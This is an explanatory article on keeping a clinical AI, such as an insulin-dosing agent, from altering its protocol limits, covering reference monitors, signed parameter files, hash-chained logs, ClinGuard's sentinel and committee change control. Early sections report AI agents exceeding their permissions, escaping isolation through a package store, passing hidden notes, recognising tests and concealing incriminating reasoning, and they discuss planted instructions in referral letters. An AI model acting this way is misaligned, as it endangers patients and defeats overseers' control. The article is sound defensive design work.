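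After OpenAI rebuilt the software store in July, the agents wrote their notes in folder names, according to the OpenAI technical report. A hospital that screens only the body of a referral letter for suspicious instructions could therefore miss one in a file name or the label of a laboratory result.

Applying this to patient records calls for caution. The messages on the board came from agents with similar goals and often offered something useful, such as a working password, while a stray line in a referral letter offers the model nothing. But the line may look more legitimate than an order to attack another company, because hospitals do change their maximum rates and could plausibly mention it in a letter. The July events demonstrate the weakness, but not how often a medical model would follow a planted limit.

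### Would a well-trained model leave its limits alone?

One could argue that a separate lock is unnecessary if developers train models to respect their limits. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that sets out how such models should behave and is meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes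 Human Control*).

The insulin agent should follow that last rule. When 8 units an hour is not enough, it should leave the patient's glucose above target, accept the poor score and call a doctor. But when Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there are no results to show whether models would follow it.

Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that training can make a large difference. After the July incident, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions, the behaviour that would lead an insulin agent to raise its own maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the new model did so in 0% of cases.

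The 0% may not hold in a hospital. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Astra recognised tests more often. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, Apollo therefore said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it, so reading that reasoning is a less dependable check than it was. Rather than rely on training alone, OpenAI now runs separate monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

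Small failure rates also matter more on a busy ward than in a test. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper bound, roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). In a unit with 20 patients on drips and hourly readings, the model would make 480 dosing decisions a day. If the maximum drip rate matters in one decision in 20, the model would have 8,760 chances a year to exceed it. At a 0.3% failure rate, it would do so about 26 times. The true rate might be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that, even if they match ward conditions perfectly.

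The evidence also comes from more than one model and more than one organisation's tests. On 3 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another laboratory.

Training a model to respect its limits is the best answer to score-seeking, but it does much less when the model has the wrong limits. Even a perfectly obedient model could propose 10 if it had accepted a false maximum of 12 from a letter. Similarly, if a threshold has drifted through learning, the software treats the new value as the limit, so the model breaks no rule by following it.

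A lock works regardless of why the model proposed a rate. If the limit check sends the drip the smaller of the proposed rate and 8, the drip can never receive more than 8 through that route. A proposal of 10 becomes 8 whether the model was optimising a score, had learned from overrides or was acting on a letter. The hospital can test this by sending proposals of 8, 8.5, 12 and 80 to the check, which is much easier than testing why a model proposes a rate.

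Good training is still useful with a lock in place, because the check would allow a rate of 8 units an hour even for a patient who needs only 1, which could be dangerous. The guarantee also holds only if the model cannot change the stored limit of 8, replace the checking program or send commands to the pump by another path. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated, but they got out through flaws in a software store that their developers had given them for installing packages.

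## How can a system be built so that the AI cannot alter its parameters?

Computer security has dealt with users who might exceed their permissions since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people was hostile and already had a legitimate login, so keeping outsiders away was not enough. An AI that doses insulin also needs a legitimate login to do its job.

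### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, a checking mechanism compares the request with a list of what that program may do. Anderson drew the list as a grid, which for the insulin drip might look like this:

| | Parameter file | Glucose readings | Pump | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Read | Read | No access | No access |
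| Limit check | Read | Read | Set the rate | Add entries |
| Release program | Add a new version | No access | No access | Add entries |
| Nurse | Read | Read and enter | Set the rate by hand | Read |

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, handle every request, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson reasoned that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standard. On the insulin unit, a vendor's update service that could set pump rates directly would need as much scrutiny as the limit check.

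The mechanism that protects the parameters must be small enough to test fully, because otherwise nobody can vouch for it. Anderson criticised a Honeywell operating system for this reason, as it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Attack tests don't make up for the lack of full testing. Anderson wrote that if a team of friendly attackers fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown.

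A limit check for insulin can be about a page of code. Suppose it accepts proposed rates from 0 to 100 units an hour in steps of 0.1, and whole-number glucose readings from 20 to 600 mg/dL. A computer can test all 1,001 × 581 = 581,581 combinations in seconds, whereas nobody can test every possible input to a language model. *Agenra* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents in general, checking each action an agent proposes with a small core of code backed by mathematical proofs. Its users still have to trust the compiler and the software that runs the core.

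Anderson's concept leaves out several things a hospital also needs, including proof of each user's identity, physical security, protected communications and reliable hardware. For example, even a perfect limit check cannot protect a patient if a visitor can press the buttons on the pump.

### The Clark-Wilson model

A reference monitor can check whether a pharmacist is allowed to write to the parameter file, but not whether the new value makes sense. If an authorised pharmacist types 80 instead of 8, the monitor will allow the change.

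In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military security was mostly about who could read information, while businesses cared more about who could change it and how. Protocol parameters are like business records. Everyone on the unit may know that the maximum is 8, and the danger is in someone changing it.

In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits important data directly. People can only run procedures that someone has certified to leave the data in a valid state. The model has four main parts, which fit the insulin protocol as follows:

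- Constrained data items are the data that need protection, such as the target range, the stop threshold and the maximum rate.
- Transformation procedures are the certified programs that may change them. Here there is one, the release program.
- Integrity verification procedures test whether the data are valid. One could confirm that the stop threshold is below the bottom of the target range and that every number has a unit.
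- Unconstrained data items are everything else that comes in, including referral letters and the AI's own proposals.

The system stores which person may run which procedure on which data. For example, a pharmacist might be allowed to run the release program on the insulin file, while the AI is not allowed to run it on any data. The security model also requires separation of duties, so the person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it.

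A procedure that takes in outside data must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The release program takes new values only from an approved change request, so a referral letter that gives a maximum of 12 can't alter the file. If the program accepts maximum rates only from 4 to 12, it will also reject the pharmacist's value of 80.

### Moving the parameters out of the model

The first step is to store the parameters in a separate file, outside the model's weights and prompt. This is not yet normal practice. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, examined existing software for AI agents and found that the rules are typically prompts that individual engineers change without review, sign-off or version history.

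Kumar and Jha sketch an alternative for an AI that suggests drug doses. A separate program enforces a numbered set of rules, which apply even if a patient's notes contain text that looks like an instruction. A log shows which version of the rules allowed or blocked each action. This is only an illustration, and the prototype they are developing is for data warehouses.

The AI still needs to read the parameters, or it would keep proposing rates that the protocol forbids. The hospital's operating system can give the AI's account permission to read the parameter file but not to write to it. The pump should accept commands only from the limit check and from staff at the bedside.

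### The signed parameter file

File permissions can fail, but a signature lets the limit check detect a changed file even if someone has got past them. The file for the insulin protocol might contain:

```
protocol:          intravenous insulin, adult intensive care
version:           14
glucose unit:      mg/dL
target range:      140 to 180
stop below:        70
maximum rate:      8 units/hour (permitted range 4 to 12)
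insulin product:   local code 2207, 1 unit/mL
approved by:       chief pharmacist
signature:         3f9a...c41e
```

To sign the file, the approver's computer calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. It then combines the hash with a private key that only the approver holds. The limit check has the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature belongs to this exact file but can't create a new signature. If the AI changes 8 to 12, the signature no longer matches the file.

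The public key also needs protection. If the AI could replace it with its own key, it could sign any file itself, so the public key should be stored with the limit check, on a computer the AI can't write to.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a file is current. Suppose version 11 had a maximum of 12, and the hospital lowered it to 8 after a patient was harmed. Version 11 still has a genuine signature, so anyone who reinstalled it would restore the old maximum. The limit check therefore needs to get the current version number from a separate source that the AI can't change.

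The limit check should verify the signature when it loads the file and again before each action. A drip can run for days, and checking only at loading would miss any change made during that time. An ordinary computer can verify a signature in well under a second, so the repeated checks add very little work. The limit check should also use the exact copy it has just verified, because someone could switch the file between verification and a second opening.

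These safeguards are not unusual for a medical device, though Hospira's LifeCare pumps accepted drug libraries without checking who sent them. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity lists authenticity, which covers integrity, and authorisation among its five security objectives, according to 24x7's *FDA updates medical device cybersecurity guidance*. The FDA updated the guidance in early 2026, but its recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes.

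### Checking a proposal of 9 units an hour

Suppose a patient's glucose is 214 mg/dL and the drip is running at 7.5 units an hour. The protocol's step at that rate is 1.5, so the AI proposes 9. The limit check verifies version 14 of the file and confirms that the glucose reading is recent, in mg/dL and above the stop threshold. It then compares the proposed 9 with the limit of 8, records both numbers in the log, sets the pump to 8 and calls a doctor.

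In pseudocode, the limit check looks like this:

```
run at every proposal, at every glucose reading and every 5 minutes:

    file = read parameter file
    if signature is invalid or version is not current:
        enter safe state and end

    glucose = latest reading
    if glucose is missing, too old or in a different unit from file:
        enter safe state and end

    proposed = new proposal, or current rate if there is none
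    if glucose < file.stop_threshold:
        rate = 0
        call nurse
    else if proposed is not a number or is below 0:
        enter safe state and end
    else:
        rate = min(proposed, file.maximum_rate)
        if proposed > file.maximum_rate: call doctor

    add proposed, rate, glucose and file.version to log
    if log fails and rate > 0:
        enter safe state and end
    set pump to rate and confirm that it has changed
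```

The program runs on a timer as well as at each proposal. If it ran only at proposals and the AI crashed or stopped responding, the drip could continue after glucose had fallen below 70. A rate of 0 goes through even if the log fails, because stopping insulin for a patient with low glucose is more urgent than recording it.

The last line matters because authorising a command doesn't guarantee that it takes effect. *Agenra* counts an authorised action as used even if the tool then fails and the result is unknown, and it doesn't undo anything. For an insulin drip, the program should check the pump's actual rate.

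An AI trying to give 9 could also try to write 12 into the file, but its account has no permission to do that, and if it got round the permission, the signature check would fail. If it substituted an old file with a higher maximum, the version number would show that the file was out of date. If it sent a command straight to the pump, the pump would reject it. The AI could also try to replace the limit check, much as one of OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software package with its own. To prevent that, the limit check should run on a separate computer that accepts only signed software and shares no package store with the AI.

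*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for wearable insulin pumps. A language model proposes doses but can't write to the pump, and a fixed program intercepts every proposal. One of its rules limits active insulin, the part of earlier doses that is still working in the body. If the cap is 6 units, for example, and 4.5 are still active, the program cuts a proposed 3 units to 1.5. If glucose is close to hypoglycaemia and falling quickly, for instance below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the program rejects the dose, leaving only the pump's slow background supply.

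Reducing a proposed dose to the maximum makes sense when the patient needs more insulin but the AI has proposed too much, while rejecting the proposal makes sense when any extra insulin would be dangerous. If the maximum is 8 units an hour, a hospital might also reject a proposal of 80, because a number that far above the maximum suggests the AI has malfunctioned, and giving 8 would still mean acting on its advice.

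The paper's claim that the pump is "impervious" to isolated errors by the language model is too strong, because an invented dose below the cap would still reach the patient. The caps also depend on patient values, such as total daily insulin, so a wrong value would give a wrong cap.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts fixed rules around an AI that learned to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients. The rules include a 60-minute wait between doses, glucose-based safety checks and daily caps. Without the wait and the caps, doses that each stay within a maximum could still add up to too much. The insulin drip has the same problem, because 8 units an hour is allowed but adds up to 192 units over 24 hours. The hospital may want a daily cap as another locked parameter.

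### Choosing a safe state

When the signature is wrong or the latest glucose reading is too old, the limit check must leave the drip in a safe state. If it refuses every new command, the pump keeps running at its last rate, which may be unsafe.

Under the University of York guidance, hospitals should plan in advance how control passes from the AI to a clinician. During the handover, the AI can keep working, hold its output steady or return to the last output known to be safe, and the hospital must define how long it may do so. The hospital must also decide whether the AI then switches off or stays on standby, and what has to happen before it can take control again.

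For the insulin drip, a reasonable design would hold the last approved rate for up to, say, 30 minutes (clinicians would have to choose the real figure) while an alarm calls a nurse. The nurse measures glucose and takes over using the printed protocol. If nobody responds in time, the drip stops, because too much insulin can cause dangerous hypoglycaemia within an hour, whereas glucose usually takes longer to rise to a dangerous level without insulin. Stopping is safe only for a while, because someone with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, if the drip stays off for hours.

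The pump itself has to run the 30-minute timer, because a limit check that has crashed can't send a command to stop. If the limit check normally sends the pump a regular signal, the pump can start the timer when the signal ends, so the timer also runs after a crash.

The AI should not be able to end the safe state by itself. Before the safe state ends, someone should find out why the check failed, restore the correct file if necessary and confirm the patient's current glucose.

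### Keeping a tamper-evident log

The log records what the AI proposed, what the pump received and which parameters were in force. Someone who can edit it could hide a change, or make an authorised change look unauthorised. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry *e* gets a hash *h* that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash change, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it stops matching at entry 500. A hash chain protects existing entries but can't supply one that nobody wrote. Missing entries were the problem at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the log contained no changes to the lead-test rule since 2006. In this design, the release program and the limit check write their own entries, so the record doesn't depend on anyone remembering to keep it.

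### What the lock misses

Suppose a patient has a glucose of 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL), which is within the target range. The laboratory system sends the number 10 without a unit, and the hospital's software wrongly labels it mg/dL. The parameter file is intact, its signature is valid, and the reading has the unit that the limit check requires. Because 10 is below the stop threshold of 70 mg/dL, the check stops the drip and calls a nurse for severe hypoglycaemia.

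An alert nurse would probably doubt the reading, because a patient with a true glucose of 10 mg/dL would very likely be unconscious. But if the patient is sedated and the nurse trusts the number, the patient may get glucose when their level is already 180 mg/dL.

The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose a patient's glucose is 30 mg/dL, low enough to kill, and the software treats it as 30 mmol/L. It multiplies by 18 to convert to mg/dL and gets 540. The AI proposes more insulin, and the limit check allows anything up to 8 units an hour.

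Rejecting impossible readings would catch some of these errors. If the software accepts only 20 to 600 mg/dL, it will reject 10. But that range is about 1.1 to 33.3 in mmol/L, so a number without a unit is believable in either unit if it falls between 20 and 33. The patient at 30 mg/dL falls in this overlap. Comparing each reading with the previous one might catch that case, since a jump from 90 to 540 mg/dL in an hour is implausible. This comparison needs its own parameter, the largest believable change, which the hospital would also have to lock.

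*Agenra* states the same limit for AI agents in general. If someone has tampered with an address directory, a message can still go to the wrong person even when the monitor follows its rule perfectly. The monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

In the notation used earlier, the dose is *d* = *f*(*x*, *p*). The lock protects *p*, the protocol parameters. The dose also depends on *x*, the patient's data, and on *f*, the calculation. When an AI proposes the dose, *f* includes the model, its prompt and any documents it retrieves. The software also uses units and drug codes to interpret the patient's data. Each of these can change the treatment while the maximum stays at 8:

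| What changes | What could happen with the maximum still at 8 | What to put under version control |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The software reads 30 mg/dL as 30 mmol/L | The unit settings and conversion rules |
| Drug codes | The insulin gets a new code and the maximum no longer applies to it | The table that links codes to products and concentrations |
| The prompt | New wording makes the AI increase the drip faster, but never above 8 | The full text of the prompt |
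| Retrieved documents | The AI follows another hospital's target range | The approved document library |
| The model | A new version gives too much insulin to patients with failing kidneys | The exact model version |

Concentration belongs with the drug codes because a pump delivers fluid by volume and uses the concentration to convert units into millilitres. If the pump is set up for 1 unit per millilitre but the bag contains 10, a rate of 8 units an hour delivers 80 units an hour while every screen still shows 8.

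Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, give a similar list for a different use of AI, writing hospital records that support bills. They note that prompts, templates, thresholds, model versions and the AI's place in the workflow all affect how a system behaves, and they want hospitals to review and track changes to each one.

A hospital could sign one release list containing the hash of every item in the table. The limit check would then block the AI if anything running differed from the list. If a vendor runs the model on its own computers, the hospital can't calculate the model's hash and has to rely on the vendor to keep the named version unchanged.

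### ClinGuard at Duke University

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), from Duke University, presents the most detailed recent design for a clinical system of this kind. It describes software that supervises an AI agent while the agent coordinates care. The main example is moving a patient from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which involves insurance rules, screening forms and referral documents. ClinGuard doesn't dose drugs, but it too must let an AI propose actions without letting the AI decide whether they meet the rules. Three of the five authors are inventors on a pending patent application that covers the system.

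The agent drafts a proposal and has no power to carry it out. A separate program, which Wu and colleagues call the sentinel, then puts the proposal through five checks in order:

1. Does the agent have permission to use this patient's data for this purpose?
2. Does every claim in the proposal point to a source?
3. Does the proposal follow the relevant policies and include everything they require?
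4. Is it complete and consistent enough to carry out?
5. How risky is it, which person is responsible and who has to sign?

The sentinel stops at the first failure. It can approve the proposal, send it back for revision, block it or pass it to a person. It uses numbered versions of the rules and a fixed copy of the patient's data from the time of the proposal, so an auditor can repeat the decision later. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

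People write the sentinel's rules, and the sentinel doesn't learn from the agent's results. This avoids the drift described earlier, in which software raises an insulin limit because doctors keep overriding it. Any change to a threshold must stay within a declared range and needs human approval. The sentinel also raises an alarm if it starts approving everything without a recent rule change, since the agent may have found a way to satisfy the checks without doing the work.

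ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't verify the policy version, contact the part of the system that signs approvals, or write to its log. That suits a referral, which can wait, but an insulin drip would need the more active safe state described above.

### The limits of ClinGuard's log

ClinGuard keeps a hash-chained log, and the software signs each entry. An entry includes hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the sentinel's assessment and the action, and identifies the exact build of the sentinel that made the decision. Adding an entry took a median of less than 0.04 milliseconds, even with 100,000 entries in the chain, and checking all 100,000 took 656 milliseconds. On the insulin unit, the limit check adds an entry at least every 5 minutes for each of 20 patients, so it would add 100,000 entries within about 17 days.

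Wu and colleagues say the chain makes tampering visible but not impossible. An administrator with enough access could delete the latest entries, leaving a shorter chain that still matched, or replace both the whole log and the program that checks it. ClinGuard therefore requires hospitals to publish the newest hash at intervals to a witness outside the operating team's control, use write-once storage, and give the hospital's oversight staff a read-only copy. If the insulin unit published a hash once an hour, someone could delete up to an hour of entries without conflicting with the hashes the witness holds, though the other two safeguards might still expose the deletion.

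### The bench tests

Wu and colleagues tested how much time the checks added and whether they caught deliberate faults. For the timing test, they ran 674 transactions based on de-identified hospital records, with 1 to 32 simulated users at once. The checks took a median of 79 to 111 milliseconds and made up less than 1% of the total time. In another test, which compressed the daily pattern of hospital arrivals into 12 minutes, their share rose to 4.03%. The median was still 93 milliseconds, so a few slow transactions probably account for the rise.

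The percentages are small partly because the language model was slow, taking about 27 seconds per transaction at the highest load. The same checks would take a larger share of the time with a faster model, so the absolute time is a better guide. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a drip that changes every half hour or so.

The fault test used 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on the hospital records. Each proposal had five faulty versions, giving 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 500 in the hospital set. A fault counted as intercepted only if the right check reacted to the faulty version and not to the original. The sentinel intercepted 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the hospital set.

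| Fault | Synthetic patients | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| A required item is missing | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| The proposal cites a policy that does not exist | 99.0% | 100% |
| The agent skips a required step | 100% | 100% |
| The patient data are out of date | 100% | 100% |
| The agent reports unfinished work as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The low figures for missing items are mostly due to a problem with the test data. Neither set contained the screening form that patients need before they enter a nursing facility, so the sentinel flagged the original proposals as well. Even so, when the team deleted a proposal's statement that a requirement such as the screening had been met, the verdict changed from a request for revision to a block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the hospital ones.

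The high figures need equal care because the team derived the faults from the sentinel's own rules. The test therefore shows that the checks work as built, not that they cover the mistakes an AI would really make. For the insulin drip, the equivalent would be to propose 9 and confirm that the check returns 8. That is worth doing, but it would not have revealed the unit error. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and plan to collect naturally occurring faults in a hospital trial.

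The bigger gap is that no transaction in these tests reached approval. All 674 in the timing test were blocked or referred to a person, partly because screening forms, insurance records and contact details were missing. The team therefore couldn't measure how often the sentinel would wrongly stop a good proposal in use, or whether it would handle an approved one correctly. Wu and colleagues point out a similar weakness in an earlier system, which intercepted all 162 staged attacks but wasn't tested on harmless cases. ClinGuard also can't yet write approved actions to a commercial health record.

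The tests used only one language model. ClinGuard's design allows a hospital to replace the agent and keep the same sentinel, which would be useful for a locked protocol, but nobody has tested that yet.

### Signed evidence before each action

ClinGuard's sentinel gathers the facts and evaluates the proposal within one system. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes trusting several independent sources instead of a single system. Each source signs a statement, called an attestation, about one fact that must be true before the AI can act.

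In one of the paper's two examples, an AI tries to prescribe a controlled drug. It declares the intended action, and a central hub gives it a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. The AI then collects signed statements from the patient record, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks the prescriber's licence. Every statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the AI can't reuse evidence from another prescription. The hub checks the signatures, confirms that nothing is missing or out of date, and applies a fixed policy. In this example, the patient must be at least 18, the licence must be valid and the interaction check must be clear. If every condition holds, the hub either carries out the action or gives the AI a permit for that action alone. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

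Both designs keep the power to act away from the AI, use fixed rules and record decisions in a tamper-evident log. They differ mainly in where the facts come from. ClinGuard checks a proposal against a stored copy of the patient's data, but Salfeld-Nebgen's hub accepts only facts that their sources have signed. ClinGuard has bench results, while Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples without measurements.

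Signed facts would partly solve the unit problem. If the laboratory signs "10 mmol/L" as a single statement, no software between the laboratory and the drip can drop or relabel the unit without invalidating the signature. But if the meter is misconfigured and the laboratory signs "10 mg/dL", the hub will accept it. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the hub can confirm who signed a fact but not that the fact is true. It also can't tell whether the policy is right, or whether someone has split a harmful plan into steps that are each allowed.

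Collecting several signatures for each action takes time, and Salfeld-Nebgen doubts it is worthwhile for frequent routine tasks. With 480 dosing decisions a day, the insulin unit might require signed evidence when a drip starts or a new bag is hung, and only a signed glucose reading for each change of rate.

Even that reading has to stay valid until the next one, which may be up to two hours away. A patient's glucose can fall a long way in that time. A shorter expiry would reduce the risk, but nurses would have to take more blood samples.

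## How does an authorised change get made?

Suppose a pharmacist on the insulin unit wants to raise the stop threshold from 70 to 80 mg/dL, so that the drip stops shortly before hypoglycaemia begins. The threshold is a locked parameter, so the pharmacist can't just type in 80. The change has to follow a change path, a fixed sequence of proposal, testing, approval, release and monitoring. A hospital could divide the work like this:

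| Step | Who does it | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An intensive care pharmacist | Old and new values with units, reason, evidence, possible harms |
| Review | A medication committee, without the proposer's vote | Who attended, objections, decision, conditions |
| Testing | An informatics analyst, on the test copy | Test cases, results, hash of the tested file |
| Shadow mode | The analyst, with two clinicians who had no part in the proposal | Every decision on which the old and new versions differed |
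| Signature | The chief pharmacist | Name, time, meaning of the signature, hash of the signed file |
| Release | The analyst, using the release program | Time, version number, patients on a drip at that moment |
| Monitoring | The unit's lead consultant, as clinical owner | Weekly counts and incidents |
| Rollback, if needed | The lead consultant | Reason, time, version number |

### Proposing and reviewing the change

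Published evidence only modestly supports the pharmacist's request. The Japanese protocol for patients recovering from pancreatic surgery stops the insulin drip when glucose falls below 80. This shows that 80 is workable, but not that it is better than 70 in a general intensive care unit. The request therefore needs to include the unit's own records of how often a reading in the 70s came just before hypoglycaemia.

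It also has to describe which patients might do worse. With a higher threshold, the insulin drip will stop more often, so some patients' glucose will rebound above 180, and someone with type 1 diabetes could develop ketoacidosis if nobody restarts the drip. The committee should ask how soon nurses recheck glucose after a stop and who decides to restart the insulin.

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a change may not approve it. A pharmacist who proposes a change can present it to the committee and answer questions but doesn't vote. The chief pharmacist signs, but somebody else must sign if the chief pharmacist proposed the change. The committee also needs members from outside the pharmacy, because the chief pharmacist may be the proposer's manager.

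*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes similar roles for AI that interprets heart measurements. Each system has a named clinical owner, and an oversight body with clinical, technical, safety and legal members approves the monitoring plan and the procedure for updates before anyone uses the system. The vendor may supply the updates, but the hospital keeps its own record of which version is running. The article is a viewpoint and doesn't test the arrangement.

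### How hospital committees work in practice

A large public hospital in China uses nutrition software to calculate what patients receive through feeding tubes and drips. Any change to the software's clinical rules, stored parameters or reference material needs approval from both nutrition experts and the IT department, according to *Development and evaluation of an integrated clinical nutrition management system for inpatients* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The hospital also keeps numbered versions and a change log. The two groups can catch different mistakes. For example, a nutrition expert might notice that a new glucose limit is unsafe, while an IT specialist might notice that it breaks another calculation. The evaluation covered prescribing, working time and user satisfaction, so it can't show how many bad changes the dual approval stopped.

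Lille University Medical Center in France puts more weight on clinical review. Three pharmacists manage its decision-support rules. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (Robert, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2023) reports that pharmacists draft each rule, and that the whole clinical pharmacy team and a committee of pharmacists, doctors, pharmacologists and laboratory specialists then validate it. They agree on what triggers the rule, how serious the problem is and what the pharmacist should do about it. Even with this review, the hospital went from 34 rules to 89 in under two years.

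Heeney and colleagues' study of prescribing systems in four countries, based on 54 interviews, found that some hospitals use several layers of committees. A pharmacy manager at an American hospital said that any drug the pharmacy wants to configure goes to an adult, paediatric or cancer committee, with another body above them. At the provider where someone monitored and reversed local alert changes, staff also reviewed those changes to find ones worth keeping.

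Committees can also approve too much. Another American hospital let every clinical trial have its own set of orders and ended up with 4,500 chemotherapy plans, which its chief medical information officer described as impossible to maintain. Such experiences made many of the hospitals more cautious about local changes. This is a reason for the insulin unit to ask whether a problem needs a new protocol parameter or only a patient setting for a few people.

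### Which values may the committee change?

ClinGuard, the Duke University software that checks an AI agent's proposals, divides everything configurable into two classes. Invariants apply to the whole deployment, and local staff can't alter them. Wu and colleagues list five:

- the checks run before every action that changes something;
- every claim has a source;
- unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval;
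- the log records every verdict;
- every care pathway has a named owner and someone to refer problems to.

Tunable values, such as confidence cutoffs, time limits and the choice of reviewer for each kind of problem, can differ between units, but only within a declared range. A safety and operations board must approve any change, and the registry that stores the rules rejects any value outside the range. For each value, the registry records the range, the cases that reviewers judged, the reason for the choice, the approver and the date of the last recalibration.

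On the insulin unit, one invariant could be that a missing glucose reading never leads to more insulin. The stop threshold would be tunable within a range of, say, 70 to 100 mg/dL. The release program would reject 60 no matter how many people had approved it. The range limits what the committee may choose, but a value within it may still be unsuitable, so the program would accept 80 only with an approved request.

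Someone who wants a threshold of 110 must first get a more senior body to widen the range. If the range is too narrow, that body will widen it so often that its approval becomes a formality, and if it is too wide, it will catch little except typing errors.

### Testing version 15

The analyst puts the new threshold into version 15 of the parameter file, on the test copy. In ClinGuard, a rule can't block anything until it has passed three kinds of test case. Applied to the insulin stop rule, they might be:

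| Type of case | Glucose reading | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Must fire | 45, 70 or 79 mg/dL | The drip stops and a nurse gets a call |
| Must not fire | 80, 81 or 150 mg/dL | The drip continues |
| Must abstain | No reading, a reading three hours old, or 75 without a unit | The rule reaches no verdict and the drip enters the safe state |

The cases at 79 and 80 are the most useful. If the analyst forgot to save the new value, the drip will continue at 79. If the program stops at "80 or below" instead of "below 80", the drip will stop at 80.

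After the edit in Boston, no two-year-old could trigger the lead-test alert, so a must-fire case would have exposed the fault that day. A program could also treat a blank reading as safe, because it is not below 80, and leave the insulin running. The must-abstain cases guard against this.

Shan and colleagues tested the Chinese nutrition system with a smaller set of five prescriptions, two within the reference ranges and three outside them. One of the three was meant to appear in red without triggering an alert. Staff compared the software's results with hand calculations, and all five prescriptions passed both before and after release. The set includes cases that must trigger an alert and cases that must not, but none tests what happens when data are missing.

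### Replaying old cases

Test cases cover only the situations somebody thought of, so ClinGuard also runs each change against a store of past transactions and compares the old and new verdicts. A reviewer has to look at anything newly blocked, and a named person has to approve anything newly allowed before the change can go ahead.

Suppose the insulin unit replays 10,000 past dosing decisions, about three weeks' worth, with these invented results:

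| | Version 15 continues the drip | Version 15 stops the drip |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 14 continued it** | 9,688 | 192 |
| **Version 14 stopped it** | 2 | 118 |

The 192 newly blocked decisions involve readings of 70 to 79, as expected. Raising the threshold can't permit insulin that the lower threshold stopped, so something else must have caused the two newly allowed decisions. The analyst finds that version 15 came with an updated table of drug codes that left out one insulin product, so the stop rule no longer applied to that product. Nobody should approve those two decisions. The analyst corrects the drug codes and repeats the replay, and both decisions move to the bottom-right cell, bringing its total to 120.

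The committee can now look at what happened after the 192 readings in the 70s. Suppose the next reading was below 70 in 45 cases and 70 or higher in the other 147. The new threshold would then stop the drip about four times for each low reading it might prevent. It would have come too late for the other 75 of the 120 low readings, which followed a reading that was either 80 or higher or already below 70.

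Replay can't show how many of the 45 would have been prevented, because the stored readings come from patients whose insulin was still running. Nobody knows what their glucose levels would have been if the insulin had stopped.

ClinGuard has a stricter rule for newly allowed actions than for newly blocked ones. This makes sense for referrals, where blocking an action usually causes a delay. But stopping insulin is itself a treatment decision and can cause harm, so the insulin unit should also name an approver for the 192 newly blocked decisions.

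### Running version 15 in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new setting runs on live data without affecting care. Version 14 continues to control the pumps while version 15 records what it would have done. At 480 decisions a day, two weeks would produce 6,720. If the versions differ as often as they did in the replay, they would disagree on about 129 of those.

Replay tests a change on tidy stored data, but live data may arrive late or incomplete. The Lille rules had passed two rounds of clinical validation, yet about a fifth of their 4,564 alerts were technically invalid. Some warned about medicines that a doctor had already stopped, because the software received the information too late. A shadow run on live data might have revealed this problem, which nobody could have found by reading the rule.

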